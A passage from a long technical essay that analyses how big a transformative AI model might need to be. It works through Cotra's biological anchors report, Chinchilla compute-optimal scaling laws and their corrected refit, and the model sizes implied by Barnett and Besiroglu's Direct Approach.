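| 0.37 | Kaplan and colleagues, dividing a compute budget | 5×10^12 | 1.5×10^30 |
| 0.74 | Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting | 7×10^13 | 2×10^31 |
| 0.8 | Median in the biological anchors report | 1.2×10^14 | 4×10^31 |
| 1 | Theory | 5×10^14 | 1.6×10^32 |
| 1.39 | Hestness and colleagues | 9×10^15 | 3×10^33 |

The two extreme exponents imply data and compute requirements that differ by a factor of 2,000. nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a discussion of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, points out that besides 0.8, Cotra's distribution gave substantial weight to exponents of 1 and above. Her model was therefore more consistent with the later evidence for an exponent near 1 than its median suggests.

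The value of α also determines how an error in the brain estimate affects total training compute. Because Cotra derives P from F, multiplying F by ten also multiplies P by ten. Each second of training then requires ten times as many operations, and the number of seconds increases by a factor of 6.3, so compute rises 63-fold.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that classifies sentences as true or false, Epoch AI suggests the horizon might be the length of the sentence. If a model runs a company, it might take months to tell whether a change in its strategy had helped.

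Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate, and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn through stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which slightly adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players need a few years of practice. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that good by hand.

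The alternative is meta-learning, which means training a model until it develops its own efficient way of learning. Testing whether a change improved a model's ability to learn complex skills may require letting it spend a long time learning one. In evolution, feedback on how well animals learned took about a generation, which often lasted months or years over the relevant period. Cotra used that generation time as a naive starting point for the horizon.

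She also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A human supervisor can reward a sensible first step without waiting for its consequences, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can combine many short steps of reasoning into a long plan. It may also learn most of what it needs from quick feedback and only a little from slow feedback. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had a horizon of about 2 minutes, although games last about 20. It still beat strong human players because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

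When a task mixes skills with short and long horizons, the average horizon is very sensitive to the proportions. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on, with whatever is left going to skills with a 32-year horizon. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. A few data points with very long horizons can account for nearly all the computation, and nobody knew how many a transformative model would need.

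Cotra divided the possible horizons into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and estimated the compute separately for each. Her medians differ from those in Epoch AI's 2022 summary.

| Horizon | Range in subjective time | Middle of the range | Median compute, Cotra | Median compute, Epoch AI | Weight, Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP | 20% |
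| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3×10^34 FLOP | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 10^37 FLOP | 15% |

Even the lowest of these medians is about 30 million times the compute used for GPT-3. The three bands use the same model and the same number of data points, and differ only in how long each data point lasts.

### How many data points does the estimate assume?

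Published figures for the data requirement differ. In the part of the report that sets out the compute estimates, Cotra gives a value for K only once, using 1,700 in a worked example about a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. At 3×10^14 parameters and an exponent of 0.8, that gives 6.5×10^14 data points, or about two per parameter. An early summary of the report gives only 10^13 data points for the same model, and a later reader gives 2.2×10^13.

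The worked example contains an error, but the error doesn't explain the difference. Cotra assumes a model with 3×10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The printed formula mistakenly uses 10^11 as the parameter count, which would give 4×10^26 FLOP. The printed answer is 2×10^25 FLOP, which is correct for 3×10^9 parameters. So she evidently calculated with K = 1,700 and made the mistake only when writing out the formula.

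Another way to work out the number of data points is to divide each compute median by 10^16 FLOP and by the middle of its horizon band. The result should be the same for all three horizons, but Cotra's medians give 3×10^13 for the short horizon, 10^14 for the medium and 3×10^14 for the long. Epoch AI's medians give the same three numbers in reverse order.

Rounding would explain both patterns. If the unrounded medians were close to 3×10^31, 3×10^34 and 3×10^37, each would be a thousand times the one before, matching the spacing of the horizon bands. The first and last are about halfway between two powers of ten, so one writer could round 3×10^31 down to 10^31 and another up to 10^32. Cotra also cut off the part of each distribution at compute levels already affordable in 2020. This could have raised the short-horizon median somewhat, but it can't explain why Epoch AI's long-horizon median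 is lower than hers.

On that reading, the compute estimates assume about 10^14 data points, or one for every three parameters. This also agrees with the row for an exponent of 0.8 in the table that starts from GPT-3. The early summary fits too, since it notes that Cotra's distributions centre about ten times higher than the summary's own figure of 10^13 data points would imply. But Cotra also writes of about ten data points per parameter as though it were near the top of what she expected, which fits a K of 1,700 better than it fits 10^14 data points.

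The discrepancy remains unresolved. Cotra derived the distributions for K and α in an earlier part of the report, and the median of a calculation with uncertain inputs need not equal the result calculated from the median inputs. The highest published figure is 65 times the lowest, so anyone who quotes a data requirement from the report should give the value of K used. This difference changes the compute estimate by nearly two orders of magnitude, compared with nine for the horizon length.

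Using 10^14 data points, the short-horizon model would train on about 100 million subjective years of experience, and the long-horizon model on about 100 trillion. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's training text amounts to about 3,000 years of reading. She noted that a long-horizon model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person, or its training would take too long to finish.

### Changing only the number of parameters

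In most neural networks, changing the number of parameters also changes the computation per second, so the effect of parameter count alone is hard to isolate. The genome anchor, another of Cotra's six estimates, separates the two. It keeps computation at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but reduces the number of parameters to 7.5×10^8, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through possible brain wirings. Each genome contained instructions for growing a brain and was far smaller than a full description of the brain's wiring.

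The genome has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the brain-size model. With an exponent of 0.8, it needs about 30,000 times fewer data points, and if the horizon stays the same, compute falls by the same factor. K cancels out of the comparison. If computation per second had also fallen in proportion to parameter count, as it would in an ordinary dense network, compute would have fallen by a factor of 12 billion.

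Smaller changes have modest effects for the same reason. If Cotra had divided 10^16 by 10 instead of 30, her model would have had 10^15 parameters instead of 3×10^14, but it would have needed only 2.4 times as much data and compute, as long as the running computation stayed fixed. An error in the brain's FLOP per second matters much more, because it affects both terms.

Cotra's published median for the genome anchor is 3×10^33 FLOP, and Epoch AI gives 10^33. Comparing the genome anchor directly with the long-horizon median slightly understates the effect of having fewer parameters, because the genome anchor also uses a longer horizon. Cotra assumed that evolution's feedback took between 1 and 32 subjective years, with a middle value of about 5, compared with 1 year for the long-horizon model. Dividing the long-horizon median of 3×10^37 FLOP by 30,000 to account for fewer parameters, then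 allowing for the longer horizon, gives about 6×10^33 FLOP, within a factor of two of her genome anchor median.

The genome anchor is hard to believe as a proposal for building a model. Each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second, far above the 1,000 at the top of Cotra's range for ordinary networks. Researchers would need something like the process by which a genome directs the growth of a brain, and nobody understands that process well enough to copy it. It is also unclear whether stochastic gradient descent could find good settings for such a compact description. If such designs were easy to find, researchers would probably have used them already to save on training costs.

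In the interpretation Cotra found more plausible, an ordinary large network might learn most of its abilities from short data points and need long ones only for the abilities that evolution provided, such as learning efficiently. The size of the genome would then limit how many long data points the network needed, but not how many parameters it had.

Cotra tested both interpretations on learning new video games. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. Under the genome anchor, training a mouse-like model to learn games quickly would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, assuming one data point per parameter, an hour per data point and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Researchers had tried and failed to produce this kind of learning, which she considered substantial evidence against the genome anchor. Under her ordinary scaling rule, the same project would have cost about $200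 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. She gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

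## How does compute-optimal scaling set a model's size?

A forecaster who uses compute-optimal scaling starts from a compute budget, rather than from a model size as Cotra did, and looks for the split between parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss. The usual rule for this split comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

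With a fixed compute budget, a developer can make a model too small or too large. A small model can be trained on a lot of text, but its improvement slows because it has too few parameters to capture more of the patterns. A very large model has enough parameters, but training it uses up the budget after very little text. The best size is somewhere in between. It is best only for training, since the calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

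### Three ways of finding the optimum

In their first approach, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of a range of sizes, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of training compute (C), they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it had processed by then (D). The best N and the best D each grew as C^0.50, so a developer with more compute should increase both in equal proportion.

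In the second, more direct approach, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving larger models fewer tokens to stay within the budget. At each budget, the final loss was high for the smallest and largest models and lower in between. The team fitted a parabola to these losses and took its lowest point as the best size. With this method, the best N grew as C^0.49 and the best D as C^0.51, although *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that such parabola fits are systematically biased.

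The third approach was to fit a single formula for the loss to all the runs and calculate the optimum from it. This gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

The three approaches gave optimal sizes of 67 billion, 63 billion and 40 billion parameters for the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, which had 280 billion. When DeepMind built Gopher, the standard advice came from Kaplan and colleagues, whose results implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with their own at 10^21 FLOP. They trained one model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the optimal size under the older rule, and one with 2.80 billion, close to the optimal size under theirs. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

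### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla itself was the larger test. With roughly the same compute as Gopher, it scored higher on MMLU and averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. It did worse than Gopher on only four of those tasks. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large public dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues gave that last result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

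DeepMind also changed other parts of the training method between the two models, including the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. In a trial on a model with 680 million parameters, the new method clearly beat the old one, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from those changes. Comparing the two models can show that 280 billion parameters was too many for the budget, but not that 70 billion was the best choice, since a model with 50 billion or 100 billion might have done as well.

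### The loss formula

The formula from the third approach is the one that forecasters use:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, even with perfect training. The third term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

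All five constants come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs. A and B set the overall size of the two terms, and α and β set how quickly the terms shrink. If α is 0.35, for example, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth.

### From a budget to a size

To find the best size for a budget C, we use C = 6ND to replace D with C/(6N). The loss then depends only on N:

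L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simpler condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is how much the loss falls when N grows by a small percentage, and the right side is the same quantity for D. If the left side were larger, the developer could reduce the loss without using more compute by making the model 1% bigger and the dataset 1% smaller. At the optimum, the two sides are equal, so shifting compute between model size and data no longer reduces the loss.

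Solving for N and D gives:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). E has dropped out, so the unpredictability of the text has no direct effect on the best split.

Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero, so the ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. The two reducible terms then shrink at the same rate, so multiplying N and D by the same factor keeps the terms in balance. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that both exponents are exactly one third, which would make the ratio (B/A)³. Its prediction that the best N grows as the square root of compute agrees with Chinchilla's data and with a separate collection of training runs called Farseer.

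If α is larger than β, the data term shrinks more slowly than the size term. Data then has to grow faster than the model to keep up, and the ratio rises with compute. If β is larger, the ratio falls. Even a small difference between the exponents matters over a long extrapolation, as the projections of Hoffmann and colleagues show. Dividing their projected tokens by the number of parameters gives these ratios:

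| Parameters | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

The three approaches nearly agree for the smallest models, which are within the range of the experiments. At 10 trillion parameters, the third approach calls for more than six times as much data as the first.

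### The 20:1 rule

The usual summary of these results is 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the whole first column of the table and is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so:

N = √(C/120)

For Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla.

For any other ratio r of tokens to parameters, the best size is √(C/(6r)). Because of the square root, a forecaster who gets the ratio wrong by a factor of ten gets the size wrong by a factor of only about 3.2 for a given compute budget, and the number of tokens wrong by the same factor in the opposite direction.

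### An error in the published constants

The third approach disagreed with the other two because of a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the first two approaches implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published confidence intervals were also suspiciously narrow. The interval for N's exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which they calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

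They did not have the original data, so they recovered most of it from a scatter plot in the paper. Each point's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. This gave them data on 245 runs. They excluded five with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

The published constants had two problems. First, the paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. At 10^11 tokens, this rounding makes the data term about 13% too large. Second, Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and with values on that scale the fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. The team confirmed this explanation.

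The last three rows of the table below come from putting each set of constants into the formulas for the optimum.

| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best size for Gopher's compute | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
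| Tokens per parameter at that budget | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP | 153 | 93 | 16 |

A forecast that uses the constants from the body of the 2022 paper will therefore underestimate the optimal model size and overestimate the optimal dataset size. The refit is consistent with the 20:1 rule and with the size DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

The corrected formula shows why Chinchilla did better than Gopher. Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, for a total loss of 2.000. Chinchilla's terms are 0.081 and 0.075, for a total of 1.974. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters reduced its loss by 0.031, but its smaller dataset added 0.057. According to the formula, a model with the best split of compute between parameters and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

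The refit leaves the ratio of tokens to parameters quite uncertain. The two exponents differ by 0.018, and each has a standard error of about 0.02, so the data don't determine whether the ratio rises, falls or stays constant as compute grows. Besiroglu and colleagues considered 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more. Restoring the five excluded runs raises the estimate of B from about 2,100 to about 12,500, with a standard error of more than 60,000, but the best ratio only moves to 25.6. The individual constants are much less certain than the ratio because an error in one can offset an error in another.

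### How far can the ratio be trusted?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the result depends on how DeepMind counted parameters. The sizes listed in the 2022 paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the same designs, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Refitting with three different sets of counts made little difference. The ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time and fell by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

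Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio change with the budget, because that number was a large share of a small model's count and a tiny share of a large one's. Researchers can easily make this kind of error, since they disagree about whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that traces much of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 rules to that choice.

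They concluded that developers can still rely on the 20:1 rule. Their study is good evidence that bookkeeping errors in the original experiments didn't produce the result. But all their fits used the original runs, so they couldn't test whether the ratio holds for larger models or different training data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality training text.

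Later studies have often fitted scaling laws to models that all had the same ratio, and Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why this is a problem. Suppose every model in an experiment has 20 tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal. The loss formula then becomes:

L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

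The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. A large A with a small B fits as well as the reverse. The best ratio depends on B/A, so an experiment that uses only the 20:1 ratio can't show whether that ratio is best. When the exponents are close but not equal, the runs contain only a little information about A and B separately.

Kricheli and colleagues proved this result for experiments with a single ratio, and also ran tests with several ratios. They trained two sets of small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One set used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes in a grid, so that N and D varied independently. Fits to the grid predicted the losses of other models better than fits to the fixed-ratio runs in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On text from Wikipedia, the fixed-ratio runs implied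 that the best size grows as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. Neither exponent is a good replacement for 0.5, since the models were tiny and E came out at zero in the grid's fit, the lowest value the researchers allowed, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of runs can affect the estimate.

It is less clear how much this matters for larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten public collections of training runs, many with larger models, the grids did better only about half the time. The original Chinchilla experiments also had better coverage than many later ones. Their ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, enough to pass a coverage test that 13 of 24 published designs failed.

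A different objection concerns the formula itself. It adds the size term and the data term separately, so it assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on how much data the model gets. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured the losses of hundreds of runs and found that it does, with N and D helping more when they grow together. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, which they fitted along with the other constants:

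L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Raising the sum to a power doesn't change which split of the budget minimizes it, so the formulas for the best N and D stay the same. But fitting the new formula gives different constants, and therefore a different best split. For the Farseer runs at 2×10^25 FLOP, the original formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new one and two estimates that assume no formula give 20 to 40. At that budget, 380 tokens per parameter corresponds to a model with 94 billion parameters, and 20 to 40 corresponds to roughly 290 billion to 410 billion.

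The new formula predicted held-out losses more accurately on most of the datasets, so it deserves some weight, though the two formulas are about equally accurate on the original Chinchilla data. But it doesn't settle whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute, because the ratio falls in the Farseer runs and rises in the runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves.

### The distance to 10^14 parameters

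A model with 10^14 parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest model in the Chinchilla fits, which had about 16 billion. It would be 1,400 times larger than Chinchilla, the largest model that DeepMind trained to test the rule, and 360 times larger than Gopher. The newer studies don't close the gap, since the largest held-out model in the work of Videau and colleagues had 25 billion parameters. By the 20:1 rule, training a model with 10^14 parameters would take 1.2×10^30 FLOP, about two million times as much compute as Chinchilla used.

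If the formula held over that whole range, the best size for a given budget would be fairly well determined. The refit's exponent for N is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. At two million times Chinchilla's compute, changing the exponent by two standard errors would change the best size by a factor of about 1.7. This calculation assumes that the trend itself stays the same, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint that it doesn't. At their highest budgets, the best size grew slightly more slowly than a power law predicts, so they warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

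The compute needed to reach a given loss is much harder to extrapolate, because it depends on E and on how quickly the other two terms shrink. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed for a target loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard method had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting would not remove the problem, though, since two fits to an artificial dataset still differed by a factor of 75 when both were within 1% of the best one.

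Under the 20:1 rule, a 14-fold to 146-fold range in compute becomes a range of about 4-fold to 12-fold in model size. A forecaster who starts from a target loss is therefore much less certain of the model's size than one who starts from a known compute budget, even if both use the same ratio.

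## What model size does loss extrapolation imply?

In the Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu reported the least training compute that reaches their target loss. The scaling law also determines the model's size, which they did not report. Under their central assumptions, the model has roughly seven to fourteen times as many parameters as the brain-size model in Cotra's report.

### From a length of text to a loss

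The loss formula has a floor, E, which no finite model reaches, so the target has to be a loss slightly above it. If E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the gap L − E is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. Reaching 90% confidence takes about 1.76 units of this evidence, so the ideal judge needs 1.76/(L − E) tokens on average. Human judges miss many clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. A model then passes as human over k tokens if L − E = 1.76 × slowdown/k. They assumed that a model whose work an expert cannot tell from a human's is at least as competent as the human, because any weakness would give it away. For example, a chess model that a grandmaster could identify only after 250 moves would nearly always finish a game undetected, so it would probably play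 at about grandmaster level.

### From a loss to a size

The middle 70% of the Epoch staff's distribution for k runs from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens, which puts the median near 21,000. Epoch AI estimates that an average scientific paper has 5,600 tokens, so the median is almost four papers long. The slowdown factor has a median of about 53, and its middle 70% runs from about 10 to 289.

At the two medians, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, and the loss must come within 0.0044 of E. In the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data, Chinchilla's own loss is 0.156 above E, about 35 times that margin.

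The cheapest model that closes the gap keeps the size term and the data term in the ratio that minimises loss for a given budget. The gap therefore determines both N and D:

N = [A(α+β)/(β(L−E))]^(1/α)

D = [B(α+β)/(α(L−E))]^(1/β)

The compute is then 6ND. The table gives the results for a gap of 0.0044 with three sets of constants.

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
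| Original fit, as printed | 4.1×10^15 | 4.7×10^18 | 1.2×10^35 |
| 2024 refit | 2.1×10^15 | 2.3×10^16 | 2.9×10^32 |
| 2024 refit with the five excluded runs restored | 1.8×10^15 | 1.2×10^15 | 1.3×10^31 |

The compute estimates differ by nearly four orders of magnitude, but the model sizes differ by little more than a factor of two. The refit barely changed A and α, which mainly determine N, but it greatly changed B and β, which mainly determine D.

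The size is less certain than this agreement suggests. Raising the refit's α by its standard error of 0.02, with the other constants unchanged, reduces N to about 3×10^14, and lowering it by the same amount raises N to 1.6×10^16. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because a fit with a different α would also have a different A.

The choice of inputs matters even more. Making the text ten times longer, or the judge ten times sharper, requires a gap one tenth as large. With the refit, that takes about 750 times as many parameters and 400,000 times as much compute.

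A developer could also reach the target with a smaller model by using more data and compute. By the refit, a model with 6×10^14 parameters could reach the central target with about three times the minimum compute and nearly ten times the data. Even with unlimited data, a model with fewer than 3×10^14 parameters (3.9×10^14 by the original fit) could not reach it, because the size term alone would exceed 0.0044. This limit happens to be almost exactly Cotra's central model size, so under the scaling law a model much smaller than hers could not reach this target.

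### Upper bounds and central estimates

Barnett and Besiroglu published their compute distribution as a graph, without percentiles. If text length and slowdown vary independently, the original constants give a median near 10^35 FLOP and a middle 70% between about 10^28 and 10^42 FLOP. The corresponding model sizes range from 2×10^12 to 7×10^18 parameters, and nearly two thirds of the probability is above 3×10^14 parameters.

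They described this whole distribution as a soft upper bound on the compute required. Its low end included amounts of compute that developers had already used, so they also produced a version that accounted for transformative AI not having arrived yet. This update moved some probability towards higher compute, but the result was still a soft upper bound rather than a central estimate.

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett wrote that, with 2022 algorithms, a model would probably need less than about 10^35 FLOP to pass as human over text longer than an average paper. This is another soft upper bound. Barnett's personal estimate of the compute required was lower, centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Barnett pointed to this lower distribution when a reader on the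 Effective Altruism Forum objected that the paper seemed to use upper-bound assumptions for its overall forecast.

Epoch AI's interactive forecast made a similar correction by formula. It reduced each estimate's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths. Applied to a median of 10^35 FLOP, this gives about 10^32. At that budget, the original constants imply a compute-optimal model with about 2×10^14 parameters, slightly smaller than Cotra's. Starting from the refit's lower median gives nearly the same size. The correction therefore reduces the implied model from much larger than the brain, under the unadjusted bound, to about the brain's size. The five-sevenths fraction is a judgement about how far imitation overstates the requirement, and no measurement supports it.

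### Sizes for a given compute budget

The next table gives the compute-optimal N and D for three budgets that span the central part of these estimates. These values don't depend on the text length or the slowdown factor, so they also apply to compute estimates from other methods, as long as the compute is used to train a dense language model in the usual way.

| Compute (FLOP) | N, 20:1 rule | D, 20:1 rule | N, original fit | D, original fit | N, 2024 refit | D, 2024 refit |
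|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 9.1×10^13 | 1.8×10^15 | 2.1×10^13 | 7.9×10^15 | 1.1×10^14 | 1.5×10^15 |
| 10^32 | 9.1×10^14 | 1.8×10^16 | 1.7×10^14 | 9.8×10^16 | 1.2×10^15 | 1.4×10^16 |
| 10^35 | 2.9×10^16 | 5.8×10^17 | 3.8×10^15 | 4.3×10^18 | 4.2×10^16 | 4.0×10^17 |

At large compute budgets, loss extrapolation implies a larger model than the brain analogy does, even though today's language models have far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. The optimal size reaches Cotra's 3×10^14 parameters at 1.1×10^31 FLOP under the 20:1 rule and at 7×10^30 FLOP under the refit. At 10^35 FLOP, both rules give a model about a hundred times larger than Cotra's. Under the original fit, more of the budget goes to data, so the optimal size doesn't reach 3×10^14 parameters until 3.5×10^32 FLOP.

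At Barnett's central estimate of 10^32 FLOP, the refit gives four times as many parameters as Cotra's model, while the original fit gives about half as many. The refit is the better guide because it corrects the original fit's errors. Neither set of constants accounts for better algorithms, which could change both the compute required and the best model size for a given compute budget.

Some details in the published work can mislead anyone who repeats these calculations. Barnett and Besiroglu's formula for the optimal size, N, omits the exponent 1/(α+β) from the constant G. This omission makes N about 11% too small with the original constants and 84% too large with the refit. Epoch AI's page for the interactive forecast lists A as 306, but Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. If the forecast's code used the lower value, its central estimates of model size and compute would both be too small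 by a factor of 2.3. Rounding the original constants also lowers the optimal size at 10^35 FLOP from 5.4×10^15 parameters to 3.8×10^15.

### Is E the unpredictability of text?

The method treats the fitted E as the true unpredictability of text, but the fit covers only one kind of network and one collection of text. If that kind of network can never learn some patterns in human writing, the fitted E will be higher than the true unpredictability, and the difference will help a judge tell the model's writing from a human's.

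Even a small difference between E and the true floor would matter. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E with a standard error of 0.03, about seven times the target gap. If E were 0.03 above the true floor, no amount of compute would reach the central target, because Epoch's median human judge would still identify the output of an infinitely large model trained on infinite data after about 3,100 tokens on average, or little more than half a paper.

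Even if large enough networks of this kind can represent any pattern in text, the fitted floor can be higher than the true floor, because Hoffmann and colleagues derive their formula only for sequences up to a maximum length. Text that can be predicted only from a clue further back counts as unpredictable, although a human judge reading the whole paper could use that clue. Models that can read longer texts should have a lower floor, so the problem is partly specific to the 2022 design. But calculations that use the 2022 constants are still unreliable for long documents, the kind the method is about.

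Barnett and Besiroglu also assumed that text has stable statistical patterns and that a long enough sample reveals them. They acknowledged that this isn't strictly true of language, since a word can depend on text arbitrarily far back. For example, the last page of a novel may depend on a detail from the first.

### Does predicting web text well mean being able to do research?

Nearly half of Chinchilla's training text came from a general collection of web pages, and most of the rest came from books, news and another web collection. None of the six parts was a collection of scientific papers. A model could reduce its average loss on this mixture by getting better at forum posts and product descriptions while improving little on research. Reaching the target would show only that a model's output passes as a sample of the mixture.

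Barnett replied that scaling exponents seem to be similar for different kinds of data, even though the coefficients can differ considerably. A forecaster could therefore allow for harder text by adding, say, two orders of magnitude to the compute estimate, which would make the model ten times larger under the 20:1 rule. Hoffmann and colleagues provide some support for the claim about exponents. When they repeated their fixed-budget experiments on a second web dataset and on computer code, the best N grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, close to the 0.49 they found for the main mixture. However, these exponents describe how to split a compute budget, and the compute needed to reach a target loss depends on how quickly the loss falls.

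Two orders of magnitude is also a modest allowance. It covers a reducible loss 2.0 to 2.3 times as large as on web text at every model size, depending on the constants used. If the reducible loss on scientific writing were five times as large as on web text, the refit would require more than 8,000 times as much compute.

The length of a paper is also a doubtful guide to how long a model must reason reliably, because research involves more than writing the paper. A good paper may report an experiment whose result nobody could have predicted from existing text, or a short equation that took years to find. Defenders can reply that a sufficiently careful judge would detect fabricated data and empty arguments, so a model that passed would have to do the underlying work. Barnett and Besiroglu did allow for a judge with special tools and unlimited time. But such a judge would have a lower slowdown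 factor, and reducing the factor from 53 to 10 makes the refit's model about 120 times larger.

The implied size could also be too large. A model could be useful for research without writing like a scientist, just as a chess program can beat every human while playing moves that no human would choose. The implied size is therefore not evidence that transformative AI needs more parameters than a brain has synapses.

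### Can the curve be extended this far?

The central compute estimate is about 10^11 times the largest fixed budget in the Chinchilla experiments under the refit, and more than 10^13 times under the original fit. Barnett and Besiroglu defended the extrapolation by pointing out that similar power laws describe models of images and other data, often over many orders of magnitude. But they acknowledged that the law's form and constants might be wrong, and that researchers had a limited understanding of scaling laws.

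Their defence makes it plausible that loss will keep falling smoothly for some distance beyond the data, but it gives much less support to a precise compute estimate eleven orders of magnitude away. The equally good fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared diverged widely when extended only 300-fold, and the three sets of constants in the first table above give results for the central target that differ by a factor of nearly 10,000.

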